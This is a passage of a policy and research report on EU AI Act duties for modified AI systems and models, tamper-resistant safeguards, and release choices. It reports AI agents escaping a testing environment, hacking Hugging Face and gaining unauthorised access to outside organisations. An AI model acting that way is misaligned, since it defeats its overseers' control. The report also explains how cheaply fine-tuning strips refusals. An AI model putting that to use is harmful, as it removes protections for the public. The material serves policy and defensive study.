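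A first provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. As worded, this opt-out suits a general-purpose chatbot but does not help the provider of a tool that was high-risk from the start. Providers of general-purpose systems have good reason to use it, since it takes only one sentence. CERRE notes that the Act does not specify where the sentence must appear or whether the provider must also back it up with technical measures. It is also unclear whether a provider that has opted out still owes help under Article 25(4), which requires written agreements with suppliers of components.

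The Act does not seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. CERRE notes this gap and adds that a provider with many API customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor them all. The original provider might therefore learn that its status has changed only when the new provider asks for documents or when something goes wrong. A company that modifies a high-risk system should notify the original provider anyway, because it will need that provider's help with the new assessment.

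### What counts as a substantial modification

A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment, although the Commission's general guide to EU product rules allows the provider to reuse earlier tests of the parts that the change did not affect.

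CERRE's first case is similar to the invented one. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and the vendor has had the tool assessed for that purpose. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that recommends candidates based on video recordings. The vendor had not validated the tool on such data. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate the changes. The retailer would then become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties, even though an HR manager might think of the changes as configuration.

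CERRE then takes the case apart into four smaller changes and leaves their status open. Each depends on what the original assessment covered:

| Change | Who makes it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, with no new data or features | Retailer | Whether the assessed purpose was recruitment in general or only entry-level shop jobs |
| HR retrains the tool periodically on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether the vendor planned for retraining, and whether any shift between demographic groups stays within the assessed limits |
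| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings | Retailer | Whether the vendor assessed the full range of settings that it offers |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Vendor | Whether the assessment anticipated such a replacement and its effect on accuracy |

In the last row, the vendor would have to repeat the assessment if the change were substantial, but it would remain the provider. In the other rows, the retailer might become the provider. If the vendor's initial assessment covers retraining and a wide range of settings, its customers can make those changes without taking over its duties. Assessing only one narrow configuration is less work for the vendor, but customers who change it might then take on those duties. CERRE calls the scope of the assessment a strategic choice for providers,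 and a buyer has reason to ask about it before signing. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) explicitly permits changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

The second case is a hospital that runs four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. System B uses that score when advising on anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward and sounds its alarms sooner for those System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's output when helping to allocate beds and plan discharges. The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this type of update in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification.

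Yet the same score may now describe a different kind of patient. Systems B and C may receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and System C may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Article 25 does not make anyone a new provider here, because none of the four systems, taken alone, has been substantially modified. Cobbe and colleagues found the same weakness in dividing a system into components. In practice, only the hospital knows how the systems fit together, so it should require each vendor to announce updates and should retest the whole sequence before accepting them.

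CERRE's list of changes that might affect compliance includes several that bear directly on safeguards: fine-tuning on different data, adding system prompts that unlock capabilities, reconfiguring input or output filters, and replacing other protections. A retailer that switched off the CV tool's filter against questions about age could therefore become its provider, even if it never altered the model. The list is a proposal for future Commission guidance and has no legal force.

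CERRE wants that guidance to leave routine updates outside the regime, arguing that companies might otherwise stop improving their systems. Its series of papers received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading. The concern is still reasonable, because having to do a new assessment would delay a security patch. CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. This would prevent a company from rebuilding a system piece by piece without reassessment.

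### Changing a general-purpose model

Article 25 covers AI systems. For models, the Act recognises that someone may modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but it does not specify when that person becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier (someone other than the original developer who changes a released model) becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

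Under the European Commission's (2025) indicative threshold, someone who modifies a model counts as a provider if the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model noticeably and involve a lot of new data, which makes new documentation and a new summary of training data worthwhile.

The comparison is easy to work through for the model in the example, with its 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. A standard estimate allows six operations per weight for every token: about two for the model's prediction and four for working out how to correct the weights. The original training therefore took

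6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and one third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The software firm fine-tunes its copy on old CVs and summaries that come to 10 million tokens. If it trains on them once, the same formula gives

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

This is 1/500,000 of the threshold. The firm would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to become the model's provider by this measure. The original figure of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations is also below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

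A modifier may not know how much computation the developer used, and may have no means of estimating it. In that case, the Commission substitutes one third of a fixed figure: 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and otherwise 10²³, the level at which it normally begins to treat a model as general-purpose. For a model with 70 billion weights, the results are as follows:

| What the modifier knows | Threshold in operations | Training tokens needed to reach it |
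|---|---|---|
| Original took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Original unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 79 billion |
| Original unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 7.9 trillion |

If the developer in the example had not disclosed its training figures, the firm's threshold would have been 63 times lower. Reaching it would still have taken nearly 8,000 times the firm's 10 million tokens.

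None of the alterations that damage safeguards comes near these numbers. The experiments described earlier severely weakened a model's safety with only about 100 harmless examples. Ordinary quantization, like the volunteer's, involves no further training, so it uses almost none of the computation that the threshold counts. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals can also do it with a tiny fraction of the original effort. Under the one-third criterion, people who make these changes remain users of somebody else's model.

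A modifier that passes the threshold has narrower duties than the original provider. It must document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training data summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties, including risk assessment and cybersecurity.

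In its guidelines, the Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API. This suggests that the host may be responsible for the change if it is also the original provider. The Commission also does not treat a hub such as Hugging Face as the provider of a model merely because a developer uploads it there.

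A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. Suppose a developer supplies its model outside the EU and has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If a software firm builds the model into a CV tool and sells the tool in the EU, the Commission regards the firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to publish a summary of the training data, which only the developer has seen. Checking the licence for such an exclusion takes minutes and should come before any technical work.

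### Whether one third is a sensible threshold

The threshold is so high that it seems to exclude the alterations that matter most for safety. The best defence of it is that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to keep a model's safeguards intact. Their duties are documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data and, for companies outside the EU, a representative inside it. If the modified model is released under a free and open-source licence, the documentation and representative requirements do not apply.

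Lowering the threshold enough to cover the software firm would therefore create paperwork for many small companies that make modest changes. It would do little about the thousands of deliberately stripped models that 10a Labs found, because the people who publish them, often under pseudonyms, are unlikely to file a summary of their training data. Computation is also a practical measure because a company can calculate it before starting work, whereas the effect on safety can be learned only through tests, and results vary between tests. Because the threshold is relative, it applies equally to those who modify small and large models.

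For models with systemic risk, the Commission also argues that the modifier should take over as provider when the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider remains responsible for foreseeable modifications. It is well known in the field that people strip refusals from open-weight models and that doing so costs little. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk should therefore assess the risk of the stripped version before release. This puts the duty on the company with the most knowledge and money, while it can still decide not to publish.

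The argument does not work for the model in the example. It was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer does not have to make such an assessment unless the Commission designates the model individually. Those who alter the model stay below the one-third threshold. As a result, no rule on models makes anyone responsible for the loss of its safeguards. The rules on AI systems cover some of the results, such as a recruitment tool or an app that makes fake nude images of real people. They do not specifically address a copy without safeguards that helps a fraudster write fake letters from a bank, so that case is left to criminal law.

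The threshold is a defensible way to decide who should document a model, but a poor way to identify who has made one more dangerous. The Commission could address this weakness for the most capable models without new legislation. Its test includes a significant change in systemic risk and treats the computing figure as only indicative, so it could regard someone who strips the safeguards from such a model as the provider of the result. It does not seem inclined to do so at present. In its published answers to common questions, it states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than one third of the original computation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission has also said that it may change its approach as the technology develops.

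### What applies now, and what the AI Office has asked

The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, it delayed those rules by 16 months for the purposes in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, and withdrew nothing that already applied. The position in December 2026 is:

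| Rules | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on systems for intimate images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III purposes, such as the CV tool | 2 December 2027 |
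| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 15 and 25 belong to the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply, so the retailer could rebuild the CV tool today without becoming its provider under the Act. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If a software firm sells its tool before December 2027, the first big update may therefore bring the tool under all the high-risk rules. The firm would do well to record now which changes it expects to make, because that record will determine later whether a change was foreseen.

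National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and they have been slow to prepare. The deadline for telling the Commission which national contact point would handle market surveillance was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Enforcement for general-purpose models has begun. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Compensation for victims depends on other laws.

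The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. Companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

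Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises press reports of the Commission's requests to the leading developers. The Commission asked how they protect their models and buildings, and how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It sent separate requests about copyright to a larger group.

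In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, linked the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic to security incidents from the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it excludes testing before a model reaches the market unless that testing takes place in real-world conditions.

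The Commission followed up in November, according to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. As reported, these questions all concern how developers look after their own models, not copies that other people have altered. If a software firm cannot get adequate documentation from a model's provider, it can use a reporting channel that, Mätzler notes, the AI Office has opened for downstream providers, alongside tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

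## Training safeguards that survive changes to the weights

A developer that wants an open-weight model to stay safe after release has to build the safeguards into the weights beforehand. Tamper resistance is how well these safeguards withstand attempts to remove them by changing the weights. Researchers usually measure it by how much fine-tuning, in tokens or steps, it takes to restore the unwanted behaviour. A step is one update of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

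Ordinary refusal training does badly by this measure. A developer adds refusals near the end of training, when the model has already learned most of what it knows. This changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning could undo even the methods designed to resist tampering. A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, or train the safeguards against simulated attempts to remove them.

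### Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they predict the next token across very large amounts of text. A model that was trained on no text about modifying viruses will struggle to explain how to do it, even after someone removes its refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this idea on biology that might help someone build a weapon. They used relatively harmless expert knowledge as a stand-in for the truly dangerous kind. Their filter has two stages:

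1. **Keyword search.** A language model drew up a list of telling terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics. A program then searched the training data for them. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training set.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter discarded every document above a chosen threshold.

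Keyword search takes little computation, but it may also flag harmless pages, such as one about kitchen hygiene that mentions pathogens. The classifier can tell the difference but needs more computation, so it makes sense to run it only on the documents that the search has flagged. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, the team estimates that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as the training. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also rises with the number of weights. If the developer in the example used the same filter for its model with 70 billion weights, the share would be about 0.83% × 6.9 ÷ 70, or 0.08%.

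The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For the strictest version, it skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens. The results therefore depend largely on the keyword search, which is cruder than the classifier and discards a good deal of harmless text.

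The team measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of sensitive biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% correct on this test, against 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general tests showed no visible loss.

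The team then fine-tuned the models on sensitive biology documents. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly defeated the safeguards that the team had added after pretraining. This helps the software firm in the example, because training its copy on old CVs cannot teach it virology, even if it weakens the refusals.

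### How much protection a filter gives

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand fine-tuning steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and the four runs in their test took about 17 hours on two processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that a single run would cost about $50, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

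Most of the protection therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain suitable documents. The documents and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect. But nobody has measured how good the documents need to be, so a developer cannot be confident about how large this obstacle is.

Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the removed data was available. They used protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins rather than from text. Biologists often release these models with open weights. When the team removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at predicting such proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. The effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored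 the lost ability, and the computing cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model.

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself, although a user with the same search engine could read them without the model. The team stopped the models from using the supplied text by adding circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the internal activity set off by harmful text. Filtering and circuit breaking together did better than either alone, but no combination withstood fine-tuning when the attacker also supplied relevant documents.

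The experiment covered one subject, and its models were weaker than others of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. Results from commercial models are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), as finding that filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so it is difficult to tell whether a poor result comes from the method or its implementation. A developer may also discover a mistake only after a long training run and have to start again, which is expensive.

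Two later studies made filtering more effective, both using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about growing vegetables in water mentions food poisoning in one sentence, their method can hide that sentence and keep the rest. In their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens left the model no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computation.

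In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the medical documents that the filter had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on these documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

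That is a twentyfold improvement, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 1/10,000 of the model's pretraining data. The method's lead over token filtering on medical questions also disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning run. These token counts are not directly comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because *Deep Ignorance* tested larger models and measured correct answers to biology questions.

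It is unclear how the protection will change as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that undoing a filter took a smaller fraction of the original training for larger models, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger fraction. The studies had different subjects, and Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. All of the models in both studies are much smaller than the larger gpt-oss model.

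### Simulating later fine-tuning during training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it does not help a developer that already has a finished model. Tamper-resistant training can start from one. The developer repeatedly simulates the fine-tuning that an attacker might do and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a version called TAR, which many later studies use for comparison. It works as follows:

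1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals or suppressed knowledge of a subject.
2. It makes a temporary copy and fine-tunes the copy on harmful material, with settings drawn at random from a prepared set.
3. It measures how unsafe the copy has become.
4. It adjusts the original weights so that similar fine-tuning would do less damage, and penalises any loss of ordinary ability.
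5. It discards the copy and starts the next round from step 2.

In a slightly simplified notation, the training looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[ S(A(θ)) ] + λ₂ · R(θ)

- **A(θ)** is the set of weights that results when the simulated attack A fine-tunes the model.
- **S** is the safety loss. It is high if the attacked copy behaves harmfully and low if the safeguard has held.
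- **E** takes the average over the different attacks in the set, so that the model does not become resistant to only one of them.
- **R** is the retention loss, which applies to the model before any attack. It rises if the model predicts harmless text less well, or if its internal activity on such text moves away from what it was when tamper-resistant training began.
- **λ₁ and λ₂** are fixed numbers that set how much safety and ability count.

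Suppose one set of weights has a safety loss of 0.3 and a retention loss of 0.5, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. With λ₁ and λ₂ both at 1, the totals are 0.8 and 1.0, so training favors the first. If the developer raises λ₂ to 2, the totals become 1.3 and 1.1, and training favors the second, which is a more useful model with weaker protection. The developer therefore has to decide how much ability to give up for safety when setting λ₁ and λ₂.

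The choice of S also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacked copy predict harmful text badly, the model learned to obstruct only the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the copy recovered quickly. They got better results for dangerous knowledge by rewarding uncertainty, so that the copy spread its guesses evenly over the possible next tokens. For refusals, they rewarded the copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

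The finished models were tested against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning and reportedly resisted attacks of hundreds of steps. This was a large improvement at the time, since earlier safeguards had failed after a handful of steps.

### TamperBench and the gap between claims and outside tests

Other researchers could not confirm that TAR was so durable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presents several case studies and warns against relying too heavily on such methods. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) summarises how small changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point, training program or set of data, were enough to overturn the original conclusions about TAR and another defence, RepNoise.

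Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for tamper resistance, and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one disturbs its internal activity while it runs. For each model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings. The team kept the most harmful result in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

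The 10% limit excludes attacks that damage a model so badly that it may be of little use to a criminal, even if it agrees to every request. Without this limit, one attack on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B reduced the model's general score from 59% to 18%.

To measure harm, Hossain and colleagues gave each model harmful requests and had an automatic judge score the answers from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher the more fully they comply and the more specific and convincing they are. Because a convincing answer can still be wrong, a high score shows that the model no longer refuses but does not prove that it could help anyone carry out the harm.

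Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Tampering accounts for only part of these scores, because the models started at different levels. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone had altered it. Larger size did not help, as Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 70 billion weights, reached 0.93 in a smaller trial.

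Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. The TAR version did best, with a worst score of about 0.76 against 0.88 for the undefended model. But few customers would choose it, because it scored only 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that drop came from answers that ignored the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

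These findings help to explain why earlier papers reported so much more resistance. Inventors of defences have claimed that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best withstand several hundred. The inventors generally chose the attacks themselves and often fixed the settings in advance, whereas a determined attacker can try many settings and keep whichever works. They also used different measures of harm and ability, so a reader could not compare one defence with another or always see how much the protection had reduced a model's ability.

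The defences help somewhat against weaker threats. Hossain and colleagues also ran a mild version of one attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster, which they had tuned for this attack, cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. The mild attack is closer to a careless firm training on data with a few bad examples than to a deliberate attempt to remove a model's safeguards. A developer might reasonably add such a defence to protect careless customers, provided that it does not advertise the model as tamper-resistant.

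TamperBench tested models trained to refuse requests, rather than models that lack the knowledge to answer them, so its results do not count against filtering. The results do show what evidence should support any developer's claim of tamper resistance. It should include tests by outsiders who were free to choose and tune their attacks, and it should report the model's general ability before and after, as well as what happens when the attacker keeps going.

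### Why the protection erodes, and whether more training helps

Zloczower and colleagues tested this last point. They surveyed 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning and divided them into two groups. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others allow the learning but try to make the model's general ability collapse along with its refusals, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

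All 15 methods make narrow assumptions about the attacker, such as that the weights will move only a short distance or that the attack will resemble a brief simulated one. The developer has to choose these assumptions before release, and the attacker can then keep training until the weights leave the region that the defence protects. Some of the methods also include a step that runs during later fine-tuning, but only the operator of a fine-tuning service can enforce it.

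To measure this in practice, the team applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each combination on harmful examples at three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, the six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

One defence, VAA, did keep harmfulness low throughout on one model, Zephyr-7B-β. In several other runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is what the second group of defences aims for. Nobody knows yet why VAA worked on that model and not on the others, so a developer cannot count on repeating that result. The tests also used a simple attack that the team did not adapt to each defence, and a more inventive attacker would probably do better.

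If short simulations are the weakness, longer ones might help. They are expensive, however, because TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update of the defended weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs one long simulated attack, records how far and in what direction the weights moved, and reuses that shift for many updates. The defender then minimises

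α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where θ is the current set of weights, δ is the recorded shift, and L measures how badly the model predicts safe responses. The first term asks the model to stay safe after the shift, and the second asks it to be safe as released. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

In the main experiment, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the researchers fine-tuned the defended models on three sets of harmful data. They then counted how often each model complied with the harmful requests in a standard collection called AdvBench:

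| Training before the attack | First set of harmful data | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did best in every column of the table, but its advantage ranged from large to almost none. After the third set, the model still complied with most harmful requests. Among the older defences, Booster did about as well as ordinary safety training, and TAR did much worse.

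The erosion argument also applies to PATCHER. Its mathematical analysis puts an upper limit on the error in the defender's training signal, but that limit rises as the real attack becomes longer than the simulated one. A developer can postpone the failure by simulating a longer attack, but the attacker still decides how long to train. For now, tamper-resistant training is best regarded as a way to make a model's safeguards harder to remove, though nobody can say in advance how much harder.

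### Knowledge, attitudes and skills with two uses

Filtering pretraining data has held up better than tamper-resistant training, but it cannot replace it everywhere. When researchers filtered out toxic text, some of the models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for specialised knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, because that knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never sees them has little from which to reconstruct it. On their account, rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests does not depend on precise facts. A model can insult people in ordinary words, and it may need to have seen abuse to recognise and reject it.

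This is a hypothesis, but the evidence supports it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering produces durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not for toxicity, the refusal of harmful requests, or narrower scientific topics. Developers who filter out one dangerous technique but keep everything around it may therefore not get a durable safeguard.

Filtering a subject out of the training data can also make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about that subject, even though the model has to recognise those questions first. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained without medical tokens learned to do this better than the unfiltered one and refused medical questions about twice as often. The researchers suspect that it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar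 ones. Filtering out whole documents worked less well, and the resulting model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusals, but should test the model on both harmless and dangerous questions afterwards.

Many forms of misuse require no specialised knowledge. A fraudster who fakes letters from a bank needs a model that writes good business letters, and so do honest customers. No filter can remove the training examples that help the fraudster and keep the ones that help everyone else, because they are the same examples. Security research is similar, because defending a computer network requires understanding how intruders break in. It remains an open question whether filtering can separate the knowledge used for defence from the knowledge used for attack.

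*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) offers a partial way around this. The method keeps sensitive text in the training data but confines most of what the model learns from it to a separate part of the network, which the developer can later delete. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had a large shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Virology text always changed the virology module but changed the core only half the time, while ordinary text always changed the core.

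Deleting a module left the model performing about as poorly on the subject as if the text had been filtered out of its training data, and this held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The loss of ability also withstood light fine-tuning about as well as the loss from filtering did. Roland and colleagues allowed only about half a million tokens in that test, and they expect an attacker with more resources to recover some of the ability.

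One training run gives the developer several versions of the model. It could keep the full version on its own servers for customers it has checked, and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. But the cybersecurity module holds what defenders need as well as what intruders need, so a hospital's security team running the published model on its own machines would have to work without that module.

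## Choosing how to release a model

Trained safeguards make downloaded weights harder to misuse but cannot prevent misuse, so the decision to publish the weights matters more than any safeguard inside them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object to treating this as a choice between open and closed. A developer can use a model only internally, offer it to selected customers, host it for the general public, release it in stages, or publish the weights, keeping less control with each option.

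### What the developer can still correct

A developer that uses a model only internally knows everyone who uses it and can change it, limit it or shut it down at any time. But the developer cannot undo harm the model has already caused or recover stolen weights. Keeping a model in-house also does not make it safe. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face.

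Limiting access to selected customers suits a model that would help defenders but is too dangerous to offer to everyone. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, April 2026) reported that Anthropic would not release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous capabilities. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic limited access through Project Glasswing, and SC Media UK describes a similar system of tiered access at OpenAI. With a short list of customers, a developer can replace the model, close an account, or contact everyone a fault has affected. But closing an account does not delete any exploits the customer has already written with the model.

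General hosted access gives the developer the same technical control, but over many more people, most of whom it does not know. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it used this control to disable both models for all customers worldwide. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards. Hosting does not prevent competitors from training their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, and closing their accounts does not remove what those models have learned.

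In a staged release, the developer gives partial access before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its safeguards or its plans. The Chinese company Z.ai tried a short version in August 2026. It announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence.

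A delay like this is useful only if the developer is prepared to extend it when the results are bad. The type of access also matters, because a hosted trial reveals jailbreaks and ordinary misuse but not what people could do by changing the weights. At least one stage should therefore let outsiders fine-tune the model, preferably on the developer's own machines, because a partner that receives the weights might leak them.

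Once the weights are public, the developer can only issue warnings and publish better versions. The release may also make the developer's closed models less secure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models that would be harder to find using those models alone. The developer can still fix vulnerabilities in its closed models.

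### Estimating the worst that others could do

Developers have often assessed open-weight models by how reliably they refuse harmful requests. This tests the model as released, which is the version a serious attacker is least likely to use. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. They want developers to consider the whole range of altered versions that others might make, including by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with other models.

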